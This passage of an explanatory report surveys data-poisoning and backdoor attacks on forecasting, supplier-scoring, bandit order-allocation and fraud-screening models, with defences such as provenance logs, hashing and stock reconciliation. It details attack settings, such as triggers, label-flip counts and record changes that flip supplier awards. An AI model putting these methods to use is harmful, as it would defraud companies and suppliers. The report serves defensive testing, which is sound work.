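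Suppose a model expects 80% of any deviation from average sales to persist into the next week. If someone overstates last week's sales by 100 units, the next three weekly forecasts rise by 80, 64 and 51 units. An order covering those three weeks would be 195 units too large, almost two units for every false sale. Alfeld and colleagues calculated the best attack of this kind and found it more effective than random or greedy changes on synthetic and real series.

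### Neural forecasters

Many neural forecasting models take in the recent history of a large number of series and forecast them all together. A series could be the sales of one item, the traffic at one sensor or the temperature at one weather station.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, present what they believe is the first backdoor attack on forecasting models. The attacker can rewrite parts of the training history but doesn't choose the model. At each chosen moment, the attacker overwrites four time steps with a trigger and the next seven with the pattern they want the model to forecast. A model trained on this history learns that the pattern follows the trigger, as it would learn any other regularity.

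Lin and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of traffic counts from Californian highways, one of weather records and one of temperatures from electricity transformers. The models used 12 time steps to forecast the next 12. The researchers designed the triggers using one neural model, FEDformer, and the attack also worked on two others, TimesNet and Autoformer. An attacker may therefore not need to know which model a company uses.

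#### What 3% of time steps means

Lin and colleagues selected 3% of the time steps in 30% of the series for poisoning. Each selected time step leads to changes in 11 steps, so the attack alters up to 33% of the steps in the attacked series, or about 10% of all the values in the table. The share is smaller if the selected time steps are close together, because the altered stretches then overlap. Multiplying 3% by 30% gives only 0.9% because it counts just the selected time steps.

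For a retailer with 20,000 items and two years of daily sales, the same settings would alter up to about 240 days in each of 6,000 items' histories, or more than 1.4 million daily figures. An attacker would need to be able to rewrite the training table or change the software that fills it. A store manager could hardly make that many changes by adjusting stock counts. The attack still worked on one of the traffic datasets at half the rate, which would still mean altering several hundred thousand figures.

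However, each altered figure can look ordinary. The trigger values stay within 0.2 standard deviations of the last value before the trigger, and the pattern values stay within 0.4. At the invented coffee depot, where weekly demand has a standard deviation of 200 bags, a planner would see four weeks within 40 bags of the week before the trigger, then seven weeks within 80 bags of it, and would have little reason to question any of them.

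#### How well the backdoor worked

On one of the traffic datasets, the forecasts of unpoisoned models differed from the attacker's pattern by 35.6 on average. When poisoned models received the trigger, their forecasts differed from that pattern by 17.5. Their error on normal data was 18.2, only slightly above the unpoisoned models' 17.3, so they forecast the attacker's pattern about as accurately as real traffic. Across the five datasets, poisoning reduced the error on the attacker's pattern by between 44% and 84%. The error on normal data rose slightly on two datasets and fell on the other three, where a company checking only normal accuracy might have preferred the poisoned model.

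Some of the improvement on the target may come from the trigger changing the model's input rather than from the poisoned training data. Lin and colleagues measured the unpoisoned models on inputs without the trigger, so their main results don't show how much the trigger alone would have changed an unpoisoned model's forecasts.

A simple trigger sometimes worked nearly as well as a carefully designed one. On the same traffic data, a trigger made of random numbers reduced FEDformer's error on the target from 39.9 to 15.7, compared with 14.1 for the designed trigger. With TimesNet, the random trigger did not reduce the error, while the designed one reduced it from 28.6 to 20.8. The skill an attacker needs evidently depends on the model, so a company should test simple triggers on its own model before assuming that only an expert could plant a backdoor.

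Lin and colleagues also found that backdoors are easier to plant at times when a clean model forecasts badly. In retail, these would probably be promotions, holidays and product launches, when people expect unusual sales anyway. A defender who can't check the whole history could start with those periods.

#### Longer forecasts and delayed effects

*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended backdoors from 12 time steps to as many as 720. It assumes a more powerful attacker, who runs the outside platform where a company trains its model and can change the training procedure as well as the data, but not the model's architecture. The attack is therefore most relevant to a company that sends its sales history to an outside firm and gets a trained model back, and less relevant when an attacker can only edit records.

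Xiang and colleagues tested six neural models on seven datasets covering electricity, weather and exchange rates. By default they poisoned 10% of the training examples, and they report that the attack remains effective at 1%. Each trigger altered 14 steps in each of two series to change the forecast for one. Across the 42 combinations of model and dataset, the average error between the forecast and the attacker's target pattern was about 0.72 for clean models, 0.67 for BackTime and 0.29 for BadTime. BadTime raised the error on normal data by only 0.7% on average. The effect weakened with distance. In the test at 720 steps, the error against the target pattern fell from 0.96 to 0.51, so the forecast followed that pattern only loosely. As with BackTime, the figures for clean models come from inputs without a trigger.

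BadTime places its trigger in the series that most influence the target. These usually include the target itself, but part of the trigger is in other series. In a shop, a trigger for coffee might be partly in the sales of filters or milk, so someone investigating a strange coffee forecast would have to check more than the coffee records to find all of it.

In BackTime, the attacker's pattern has to start immediately after the trigger and at the same time in every series. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack without this restriction. The attacker builds a delay into the trigger, and the delay can differ between series. The attacker has full access to the training data but knows nothing about the model. In the paper's example, false traffic forecasts affect a main road after one hour and the roads around metro stations after two and a half hours.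 For a retailer, odd sales in one week could raise the forecast for a holiday several weeks later, when a large order would look normal.

#### Finding and removing these backdoors

Lin and colleagues tested two anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD, which learn what normal series look like and flag departures. They reported AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65 for finding BackTime's changes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Xiang and colleagues found BackTime easier to detect, with an average AUC of up to 0.80 on one electricity dataset. They were comparing BackTime with their own attack and used different datasets and settings from Lin and colleagues, so the two results don't directly conflict.

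Even an AUC of 0.80 was of little practical use. On that dataset, GDN caught only about 6% of the poisoned data when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of the clean data. At that rate, a retailer with 20,000 items would have about 1,000 to check each time, and the list would be hardly better than a random selection. The AUC alone can obscure this, so buyers also need to know what share of poisoned records a detector catches at a tolerable number of false alarms. The detectors were better at finding crude changes. When Xiang and colleagues shifted values by three standard deviations, the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, while the averages for BadTime's own trigger lay between 0.44 and 0.63.

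Xiang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor from a TimesNet model on three datasets. Further training on clean data removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor's effect when they used 5% of the training data, and 86% to 95% when they used half of it. Pruning, which deletes parts of the network that stay mostly inactive on clean data, removed only 12% to 34%. Error on normal data stayed close to that of a clean model throughout, so a company can't use it to judge whether the repair has worked. To check, the company would need to know the trigger or have a way to search for it.

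### Forecast error and the cost of the decision

These tests on neural models measured the effect on forecasts, but a company pays for orders, and a forecast error can cost a lot or nothing. The supermarket branch in the first section needed 180 bags of coffee, exactly fifteen cases of twelve. If the software rounds up to full cases, raising the forecast by one bag adds a case to the order, while lowering it by eleven bags leaves the order unchanged.

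The harm from an attack also depends on whether it makes the forecast too high or too low. Suppose the coffee depot orders its forecast of 1,000 bags plus a fixed reserve of 329, and that each unsold bag costs 10 cents and each missed sale costs $1.90. A forecast 200 bags too high adds about $12 to the expected weekly cost of unsold bags and missed sales, while one 200 bags too low adds about $34. Both errors give the same MAE, so the two attacks would look equally harmful in a test that reported only forecast error.

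*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces GridTroj, a backdoor attack designed around this difference. It concerns electricity distribution, not retail, but the steps are similar to those in an ordering system. A model makes a forecast, a program turns the forecast into a plan, and the operator bears the cost if the plan doesn't suit what happens.

The simulated grids contained solar panels, batteries and electric car chargers, and most also had wind turbines. A neural model called PatchTST forecast the next day in 15-minute steps, and a solver used the forecast to plan the grid's operation. Chen and colleagues then applied each plan to the actual conditions and compared the result with the best plan possible with perfect knowledge. They did this for three planning tasks on four standard grid layouts, with 200 scenarios for each combination.

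The attacker could insert poisoned data and observe the inputs and outputs of both the forecasting model and the planning program, but did not know the model's design. BackTime and BadTime target a simple pattern chosen in advance. GridTroj selects the series, time of day and pattern based on how much they worsen the plan. The table shows how far each result was from the best possible one, averaged over the four layouts.

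| Planning task | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic dispatch: when to buy power and use batteries | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Both combined, with car charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

Economic dispatch is closest to purchasing because its result is an operating cost. The result for voltage control combines lost power with penalties for voltages outside the permitted range, so its percentages do not measure cost alone.

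Per unit of movement in the forecast, GridTroj worsened the result by about a third more than BackTime in economic dispatch and by nearly twice as much in voltage control. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of GridTroj that plans around cost, the gap in economic dispatch fell from 18.5% to 13.6%, almost the same as BackTime's. Most of GridTroj's advantage in that task therefore seems to come from choosing expensive errors.

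On one simulated day, for example, the triggered model forecast too much solar power. The voltage-control settings stayed the same, but the batteries did not charge enough in advance, the grid had to buy power at peak prices, and the operator had to cut back car charging in the evening. In a version where the operator could not cut back car charging, the solver found no workable plan. Similarly, an inflated sales forecast might have no effect on an item with months of stock but cause a large unnecessary order for one that is about to run out.

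GridTroj's MAE on inputs without the trigger was 4% to 6% higher than the clean model's on three of the grid layouts and 16% higher on the smallest. An operator watching average accuracy would probably not find the smaller increases suspicious.

The anomaly detectors USAD and FCVAE did not help against GridTroj either. Their AUCs on its poisoned data were 0.504 and 0.505, which is close to guessing. They did better on BackTime, with 0.660 and 0.728, and best on an older attack that poisons half of the training samples, with 0.782 and 0.821.

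Simple physical rules could expose some attacks. Chen and colleagues note that BackTime and BadTime may produce values that show solar power at night, or wind power that doesn't match the wind speed. GridTroj produced almost no such violations. A retailer could similarly check for sales on days when a branch was closed, or for more units sold than the branch had in stock. These checks are easy to run and would catch a careless attacker, but an attacker who knew the rules could avoid breaking them.

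The GridTroj results have some limits as evidence about ordering. Chen and colleagues don't state what share of the data they altered overall. They also train the forecasting model together with the trigger, and don't report separately how well the attack works if a company trains its own model on the poisoned data. The percentages could be quite different for a shop, because power plans depend on exact timing within a day, whereas unsold stock carries over and can absorb some errors. But the main point should still apply, because the same thing happens in the depot example, which assumes only that unsold units and missed sales have unequal costs.

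A company testing its own system should run the poisoned forecasts through its real ordering rules, including reserves, case sizes and lead times. It should record the quantity ordered from each supplier as well as the total cost, because a supplier can gain from larger orders that barely raise the buyer's costs.

### Models these tests leave out

None of these tests used gradient-boosted trees, although they are common in retail forecasting. Such a model adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree sorts records into groups and predicts roughly the average of each group, so a single record has limited influence if the software requires a minimum number of records per group. A tree's prediction also doesn't keep growing with an input, as a linear model's can, which would probably weaken the one-record backdoor. But a few dozen false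 rows that shared a rare promotion code could form their own group. These conclusions are inferred from how the method works, so a company that uses gradient-boosted trees would have to test its own model to confirm them.

The neural models in these tests also trained on the data under attack. None was a large forecasting model pretrained on other companies' data, so the results don't show how much of a backdoor such a model would learn from brief further training on poisoned sales records.

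| Test | Data | What the attacker altered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, linear regression | Health care, loans, real estate | Added false records within the normal range of values | Squared error up to 155.7 times higher |
| Liang and colleagues, linear and neural models | Electricity demand | Training records screened by an outlier detector | Corrupted forecasts despite the detector |
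| Peinemann and colleagues, linear and neural models | Spam, phishing, images and other benchmarks | One added record | Backdoor with little or no effect on normal predictions |
| Alfeld and colleagues, autoregressive model | Synthetic and real series | Recent inputs only (input manipulation) | Forecasts moved towards the attacker's chosen values |
| Lin and colleagues, BackTime on neural models | Traffic, weather, transformer temperatures | Up to about 10% of all values | Error on the target down 44% to 84% |
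| Xiang and colleagues, BadTime on neural models | Electricity, weather, exchange rates | 10% of training examples, plus the training procedure | Average error on the target 0.29, against 0.72 for clean models |
| Liu and colleagues, delayed backdoor on neural models | Five real-world datasets | Training history, with a separate delay for each series | Attacker's pattern appears later in the forecast |
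| Chen and colleagues, GridTroj on neural models | Simulated power grids | Training data and model training; overall share not stated | Dispatch cost 18.5% above the best possible, against 1.3% for a clean model |

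## Testing models that choose suppliers or flag suspect purchases

A forecast determines how much a company buys, but other models can determine which supplier gets the order and whether anyone checks the invoice. Some models score suppliers on delivery, price and quality records. Others divide orders among suppliers and adjust the shares based on how earlier orders turned out. Screening models flag purchases that may be fraudulent or against company rules.

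No published experiment appears to have poisoned the records used for supplier selection, bid evaluation or purchase-price prediction. The nearest evidence comes from online recommendations, simulated choices between abstract options, intrusion detectors and fraud detectors for online shops, so any conclusion about purchasing drawn from it is an inference.

### Supplier scores

Suppose a company gives a contract to whichever of two suppliers has the better delivery record. Each has made 200 deliveries. Supplier A was on time for 192 of them (96%) and supplier B for 188 (94%). The table shows how many records someone would have to falsify to put B ahead.

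| Change to the records | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Mark A's on-time deliveries as late | 5 |
| Add false late deliveries for A | 5 |
| Mark B's late deliveries as on time | 5 |
| Delete B's late deliveries | 5 |
| Delete A's on-time deliveries | 67 |
| Add false on-time deliveries for B | 101 |

Late deliveries are rare, so each one has a large effect on the score, but some of the false records are also easier to find. If someone has falsely marked five of A's deliveries as late, A has only 13 late deliveries in total, and a buyer could compare all of them with the signed delivery notes. Software usually works out lateness by comparing the promised date with the date the goods were booked in, so either date may be the false entry. A punctual delivery will appear late if someone moves the promised date earlier or books the goods in a day after they arrived, though busy warehouse staff may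 also book goods in late innocently.

The original gap between the suppliers is too small to mean much. If their true rates were 96% and 94%, chance alone would put the worse supplier ahead in about 15% of samples of this size. An alert for every change in the ranking would therefore produce many false alarms.

Most supplier scores also include price and quality. Falsely low prices or missing defect reports would favour a supplier, and the opposite errors would harm it. Including these factors can reduce the effect of each false delivery record. If delivery counts for 30% of the score and A also leads by three points on price, someone would have to mark 25 of A's deliveries as late instead of five.

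The rule that turns scores into orders matters just as much. Five false records move all of the volume if the best score wins the whole contract, but less than 1% of it if the company splits the volume in proportion to the on-time rates. A company can test this without training a model by calculating the smallest number of changed records that would have reversed each recent award. Awards that depend on only a few records deserve a manual check.

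### Rankings based on many buyers' ratings

An online purchasing marketplace might rank suppliers using ratings from many buyers, much as a shopping site recommends products. The closest evidence on poisoning such rankings comes from recommender systems. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) attacked a common design called matrix factorization. It assigns each user and each item a list of numbers, chosen so that combining a user's list with an item's list approximates the rating that user gave the item. The system then uses these lists to predict the missing ratings and recommends the items with the highest predictions.

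The attacker could add fake users but not change anyone else's ratings. Each fake user gave the target the highest possible score and rated up to 20 other items in a way that resembled normal behaviour. The test used data from the review site Yelp, with 11,534 real users. Adding 0.5% fake users (about 58 accounts) raised the share of real users who saw the target in their top ten from 0.15% to 22.6%, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets.

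Fang and colleagues then trained a detector on 800 fake users and 800 normal ones and removed every account it flagged. The target still reached 4.7% of users. Under a cruder attack, whose fake users rated random items, the removals cut the target's reach from 16.2% to 0.6%. The detector was trained on examples of the same attack it had to find, an advantage that a real marketplace would lack. It also helped much less against larger attacks. With 3% fake users, the removals cut the target's reach only from 54.3% to 39.7% of real users.

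In these tests the attacker knew all the ratings and the system's settings, though the attack still worked with only some of the ratings. *Spattack* (2025) criticises several earlier attacks for assuming access to the complete history, which is often unrealistic. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports that its attack made target items more visible with as few as 0.05% fake profiles. The attack used a second item to connect the target with the intended users.

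These results are most relevant to marketplaces where anyone can open a buyer account. Inside one company, a few dozen new buyers would be easy to notice, and supplier scores probably depend more on delivery records than on ratings.

### Order allocation that learns from outcomes

A company can also learn which supplier is best by placing orders and recording the results. Algorithms that do this are called bandits. They mostly choose the supplier with the best results so far, but occasionally try others in case one is better. The result of each order is called its reward, and might combine punctuality, quality and price.

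*An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement* (2015) describes an algorithm that first buys one unit from every supplier to estimate their quality. It then buys each further unit from the supplier with the best balance of quality and cost, allowing for uncertainty in the quality estimate. False defect records can do lasting harm here because a supplier that looks bad gets few or no further orders, which leaves few new records to correct the false ones. Similarly, the forecasts in the second section stayed low because empty shelves hid the true demand.

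#### Changing stored results

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who alters stored rewards before the algorithm's next update, as someone might edit delivery records before a nightly run. In their simulation, an algorithm chose among five options for 1,000 rounds, and the attacker then changed the rewards to promote the worst option. In all 1,000 trials, the attack made the algorithm at least 95% likely to choose that option next.

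The changes were less than 10% of the rewards' overall size for an algorithm called epsilon-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. These percentages measure how much the attacker changed the values, not how many records they changed.

Such attacks require few changed records, partly because a bandit has little data on the options it rarely chooses. If 900 of 1,000 orders went to the best supplier and ten to a poor one, an attacker can transform the poor supplier's average by changing those ten records. The records of new and rarely used suppliers therefore need the most careful checking, although they involve the least money.

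#### Changing results as they arrive

In a second attack, the attacker sees each choice and can alter its reward before the algorithm learns from it. Whenever the algorithm chooses anything except the target, the attacker lowers the recorded reward to make that choice look worse than the target. Liu and Shroff prove that, with high probability, this makes any bandit algorithm that normally performs well choose the target in all but a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, even if the attacker doesn't know which algorithm it is.

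The total change the attacker has to make grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because a good bandit algorithm soon stops choosing options that look inferior and the attacker rarely needs to intervene. Going from 1,000 orders to 100,000 would increase the total change by only about two thirds.

This attack puts false records in the histories of the favoured supplier's competitors and never changes the favoured supplier's own. An auditor who examined only that supplier's deliveries would find them all genuine.

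Some bandit algorithms come with guarantees that they are robust to corrupted rewards. Liu and Shroff explain that the guarantees they reviewed assume the attacker must corrupt the rewards before the algorithm chooses. Someone who edits a delivery record already knows which supplier received the order, so such a guarantee wouldn't cover that attack.

The attacker in that proof can change a reward by any amount, which is unrealistic if the field accepts only "late" or "on time". In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only add a limited number of fake results within a permitted range. They prove that this attacker can still make a class of bandit algorithms choose the target in nearly all rounds, with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This is the closest analogue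 to adding false delivery records, though the experiments did not involve suppliers.

Research on bandit algorithms for procurement has mostly dealt with suppliers that may misreport their costs or capabilities, rather than with data poisoning. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes several designs for buying from such suppliers. A payment rule that encourages honest bids doesn't stop someone from editing the buyer's own record of what arrived.

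### Screening for fraud and broken rules

A screening model learns from past purchases with labels such as "legitimate" or "fraudulent". An attacker can label fraudulent invoices as legitimate so that the model passes similar ones, or label a competitor's honest invoices as fraudulent so that the model flags more of that competitor's later invoices for investigation, which may delay payment. The attacker may not need access to the invoices. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists realistic ways to change only the labels, including a compromised labelling tool and an insider who can edit the label field.

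The number of labels an attacker must change depends on the threshold for flagging a purchase. Suppose 60 of 100 past invoices of a certain type were fraudulent, and the model gives new ones a 60% probability of fraud. If it flags anything above 50%, an attacker can stop the flags by relabelling 11 of the fraudulent invoices as legitimate. If missing a fraud costs ten times as much as an unnecessary investigation, the best threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and the attacker would have to relabel 51. A lower threshold causes more false alarms but makes this kind of poisoning harder.

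#### ERP-RiskBench

The most relevant test data for purchase screening come from Mishra (2026), in *ERP-RiskBench*, which combines four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Share labelled risky |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders from a real multinational company | 251,734 | 3.8% |
| Real credit card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% |
| Simulated mobile payments | 500,000 | 1.2% |
| Synthetic ERP purchases with six planted problems, such as duplicate invoices | 500,000 | 2.0% |

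The real purchase orders had no fraud labels, so Mishra labeled them using rules. For many orders, the amounts on the purchase order, goods receipt and invoice had to agree within a tolerance. Orders labeled "risky" had broken a rule but were not confirmed frauds. Mismatches between the three amounts were also among the model's most informative inputs, so the model partly relearned the rule used to create its labels.

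The evaluation is stricter than usual. Mishra held back the latest 20% of records for a final test. In cross-validation on the rest, Mishra kept all records from one vendor or purchase order on the same side of each split, so a model couldn't score well by recognising vendors from the training data. Steps that learn from data, such as filling in missing values, used only the training part.

The performance measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Splitting the records at random raised the score by 0.08 to 0.12, which suggests that studies using random splits overstate how well their detectors work. The best model, a combination of several tree-based models, scored 0.651 on the real purchase orders. Without any attack, it caught 62.5% of the risky cases, and about a third of its flags were wrong.

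ERP-RiskBench's stress tests added missing values, shifted amounts and new types of fraud to the test data but left the training data unchanged, so they did not test poisoning. For the new types of fraud, the best model's coefficient fell by about 0.09. Mishra's only paragraph on attackers is about fraudsters who change their behaviour to avoid detection.

The proposed deployment creates a route for poisoning because auditors' decisions become labels for retraining. An auditor who dismisses valid flags, whether for a bribe or to clear a backlog, would train the next model not to raise similar ones. A careful split between training and test data wouldn't reveal this if the same auditor had labelled both, so someone independent would need to label the test cases.

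#### What flipped labels did to other detectors

*Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks* (Butt, Hussien and colleagues, 2023) tests network intrusion detectors and, despite its title, does not test models that order goods or choose suppliers. Its data describe connections to a simulated military network from 1998. An ordering system appears only in a hypothetical example, where an intruder gets past a poisoned detector and then edits orders directly.

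Butt and colleagues trained each detector on clean labels, on labels flipped at random, and on labels flipped for the cases closest to the boundary between "normal" and "attack". They give the rate of random flips as 20% in some places and 10% in another. The table shows the accuracy of four of their models.

| Model | Clean labels | Random flips | Flips near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 85.8% | 87.0% | 54.9% |
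| Support vector classifier | 84.7% | 84.8% | 56.9% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 82.5% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 82.9% | 86.2% | 84.0% |

These figures contradict the paper's conclusions. The paper says random flips made every model worse, but among these four only the random forest lost accuracy. It also calls logistic regression the most resilient to both attacks and the random forest the most vulnerable, although flips near the boundary lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 31 percentage points and did not lower the random forest's. After those flips, the support vector classifier labelled every connection an attack. A purchase screener that failed this way would flag every invoice, and staff would notice immediately.

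*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) also found linear models more sensitive. On images of handwritten digits, flipping 20% of labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while a random forest never lost more than 0.75 points. This is mildly reassuring for purchase screening, where tree-based models did best in ERP-RiskBench. But a more capable attacker would choose which labels to flip instead of flipping them at random. *Timber!* (2024) studies white-box attackers who do this to a decision tree's training labels.

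Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes an experiment on fraud detection for online shops, which is closer to purchasing. Poisoning reduced accuracy from 95% to 81.5%. In a backdoor test, a support vector model was easier to compromise than a linear one because it could learn exceptions for a few unusual records. The model that best resists general damage may therefore not best resist a backdoor, so a company has to test for both.

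### Price estimates and bids

Some models estimate a fair price from past purchases, and buyers compare new bids with it. Inflated prices in the history would make an overpriced bid look normal, while falsely low ones would make honest bids look expensive. In the closest test, Jagielski and colleagues attacked linear regression models, including some trained on real-estate data. One of their attacks was fast and needed only limited knowledge of how the model was trained. Estimates of purchase prices could be easier to distort, since a company may buy a specialised part only a few times a year and have few genuine records to outweigh a false one.

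A company could test how poisoning affects a model that chooses suppliers by training it on data with a few altered prices or delivery records, replaying past tenders, and counting how many contracts go to a different supplier and how much they are worth.

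## Tracing training records to their source

The tests in the last two sections start from a history that the tester believes is clean. To find out whether its history is clean, a company has to trace the records to the people and systems that wrote them and compare the records with evidence that those people and systems don't control.

### Listing who can change the table

Tracing starts with a list of every person, program and partner that can write to the training table, directly or through a table that feeds it. For the supermarket's coffee, the list includes the tills, the overnight transfer job, the staff who correct stock figures, the engineers who maintain the joining code, and the marketing team with its promotions spreadsheet. Customers who announce future demand and suppliers who send delivery dates belong on it too.

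Asking each department would probably miss some of these. *LINEAGEX* (2025) describes a tool that reads a company's database queries and traces each resulting column to its source columns. It can work from query logs, without connecting to the database. For a column of weekly sales, it could show whether the figures come straight from the tills or pass through a table of manual adjustments. Query logs don't show accounts that could write to the table but haven't yet, such as a former contractor's login, so the list also needs the accounts found in the database's permission settings.

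### Recording what happened to each batch

For each batch of records that enters or changes the table, the company should log the source, the account or program that wrote it, the time, and any transformation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small example using OpenLineage, an open format for such logs. Its pipeline loads a table, checks it, fills in missing values and checks it again. Each stage logs its start and finish, the datasets it read and wrote, their columns, and the number of rows and empty cells in each input. A graph drawn from the log shows that the clean table went through the filling-in stage, so later users can tell that six of its values are estimates. Users of an ordering system need the same warning if software estimates what a sold-out branch would have sold.

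Comparing row counts between two stages detects added or deleted records, but not a quantity changed from 6 to 60. Logging the total quantity of each batch as well would catch that change, unless the attacker offset it elsewhere in the batch.

Ordinary logs often describe whole files. If one file holds a day's sales from 400 branches, knowing where the file came from helps little in tracing a single false row. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) proposes recording the history of each record instead. A reasonable compromise would be to log till data by batch and manual corrections one by one, because corrections are fewer and a person can type any figure into them.

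A company that trains a model to screen purchases also needs a record of who set each label. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system called LIFEDATA that stores each version of a dataset with its labels and information about who assigned them. If the company discovers that an auditor was bribed, it can use such a record to find every label that auditor set.

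### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from data. Changing even one digit gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same code. A company can therefore hash a batch when it arrives, hash it again before training, and compare the two codes to see whether the data has changed. A digital signature also ties the batch to a signer, who creates it with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

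*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) presents a system that gives every dataset a signed manifest, a file that describes the data and lists their hashes. Whoever trains the model checks the manifest first. The system protects the training software and the finished model in the same way. In an ordering system, the code that joins the data needs the same protection.

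The system should hash a sales history in pieces, for example with one hash for each branch and day. A single hash for the whole table would change every night, because new sales arrive daily and staff correct old ones, but most of the smaller hashes would stay the same. Staff should enter a correction as a new signed record that refers to the original row, because overwriting the row would invalidate the hash of the original batch.

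*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) uses a Merkle tree, which hashes each record and then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole dataset. Changing any record changes the final hash. For a retailer with 20,000 items and two years of daily figures, or 14.6 million records, proving that a record belongs to the dataset takes only about 24 extra hashes.

Dahme experimented on a model that recognises vehicles by their sound. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car" made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 48 labels were 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the truck examples used for training. Misclassifying nearly every truck should have lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points, so the clean model may already have mistaken many trucks for other vehicles. In Dahme's implementation, the training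 program stops if the label file no longer matches the stored hash.

#### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash shows only that the data haven't changed since someone calculated the hash. It doesn't show that the figures were true or that the batch was complete. If a store manager enters 60 false sales at noon and the system hashes the day's sales at midnight, the false sales get a valid hash. Dahme's check would also pass if the attacker changed the labels before hashing. Signing each sale at the till would leave less time for tampering than signing a nightly file.

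The check also fails if an attacker can replace the stored hash along with the data. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, researchers have moved from editable logs towards records that make any change detectable, sometimes by storing the final hash on a blockchain. A blockchain is probably more than a single company needs. Sending the hash to an outside auditor every night would also create a copy that the company's own administrators can't change.

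Stokes and colleagues assume the computers, the signing system and the manifest database are secure. An intruder who controls the ERP system or has stolen a signing key would break that assumption.

### Comparing the table with its sources

Before each retraining, the company can run the approved joining code on the signed source batches and compare the result with the table the model is about to train on. The two should be identical, since a legitimate transformation, such as merging two product codes after a change of pack size, affects both. Any extra row, missing row or changed value needs an explanation.

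This comparison finds false sales that exist only in the forecasting copy, which a stock count would miss. However, it can't detect changes made in the ERP system before the signing.

The company should move rows that don't match the source to a separate table and, if the source has passed its own checks, train on the source's version. Deleting the rows can distort the orders. At the invented coffee depot, discarding the busiest 4% of weeks would lower the order from 1,329 bags to about 1,271, almost as low as the 1,268 an attacker would get by overwriting those weeks with low figures. An attacker could therefore make easily detected changes to genuine busy weeks, hoping that the company deletes them.

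### What CISA and its partners ask for

Official guidance asks for many of the same steps. America's National Security Agency wrote NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) together with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The notice that announced it in May, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read it. The guidance asks organisations to:

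- keep a signed, append-only ledger of where data came from and how they changed, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed;
- check data for false or malicious material before taking them in, and sign them at that point;
- have whoever revises the data sign the revision, using signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge;
- store each lasting update as a new entry with the change documented;
- verify the database's certificate at every training run and, if the check fails, abort the training and audit the whole database;
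- consider requiring outside suppliers of data and models to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data.

A retailer that stops a training run still has to order goods, so it needs an earlier approved model to fall back on. Quantum-resistant signatures seem less urgent for a company that trains on two years of sales than for one whose records must stay trustworthy for decades.

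The guidance reports no test of these measures against poisoning. Its most specific figures come from earlier research on datasets collected from the web. An attacker could buy expired web addresses that a dataset pointed to and replace their content, in one case for as little as $60. Hashes work well against that attack because they can show that content has changed since it was listed. But a false sale in an ERP system may have been false when it was first recorded, and a hash would not reveal that.

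*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), which tested AI research agents on a poisoned dataset, provides some evidence that checking the origins of data helps. The agents fully detected the poisoning in 58.67% of runs with an audit of the dataset's provenance, compared with 14.0% when the researchers gave them a scientist persona instead. Because the agents were handling scientific data, the result is only weak evidence of how well an audit would work on sales records.

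### Reconciling sales with stock and payments

NSA uses a definition of data integrity that includes "conformance with all business rules regarding its relationship with other data". For sales records, one such rule is that every sale should remove goods from the shelf and bring in money. Comparing the records with separate evidence of the goods and the money is called reconciliation.

Suppose a branch starts the month with 500 bags of coffee, receives 300 more and records 260 as sold. It should have 540 left. If staff count 600 and the other figures are right, 60 of the bags recorded as sold never left the branch. Actual sales were therefore 200 bags, so the sales history overstates demand by 30%.

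There are also innocent explanations for a count of 600:

- The supplier delivered 360 bags and someone booked in 300.
- Customers returned 60 bags, and staff put them back on the shelf without recording it.
- Customers have paid for 60 bags but not collected them.
- A delivery arrived before the count but went into the system afterwards.
- Cashiers scanned one bag of coffee several times for customers who were buying a mixture of varieties. The other varieties would then show a matching shortage.
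- Staff miscounted, either this month or last.

A recount and a look at similar products would quickly settle several of these. Theft can't explain the surplus, because it leaves fewer goods than the record shows, but it can hide false sales. If thieves had also taken 40 bags, the count would be 560 and the gap only 20. The retailer that Kang and Gershwin studied had stock records that were wrong by six units or more for about a quarter of items, so a small gap is hardly suspicious. A gap that grows in the same direction every month deserves more attention.

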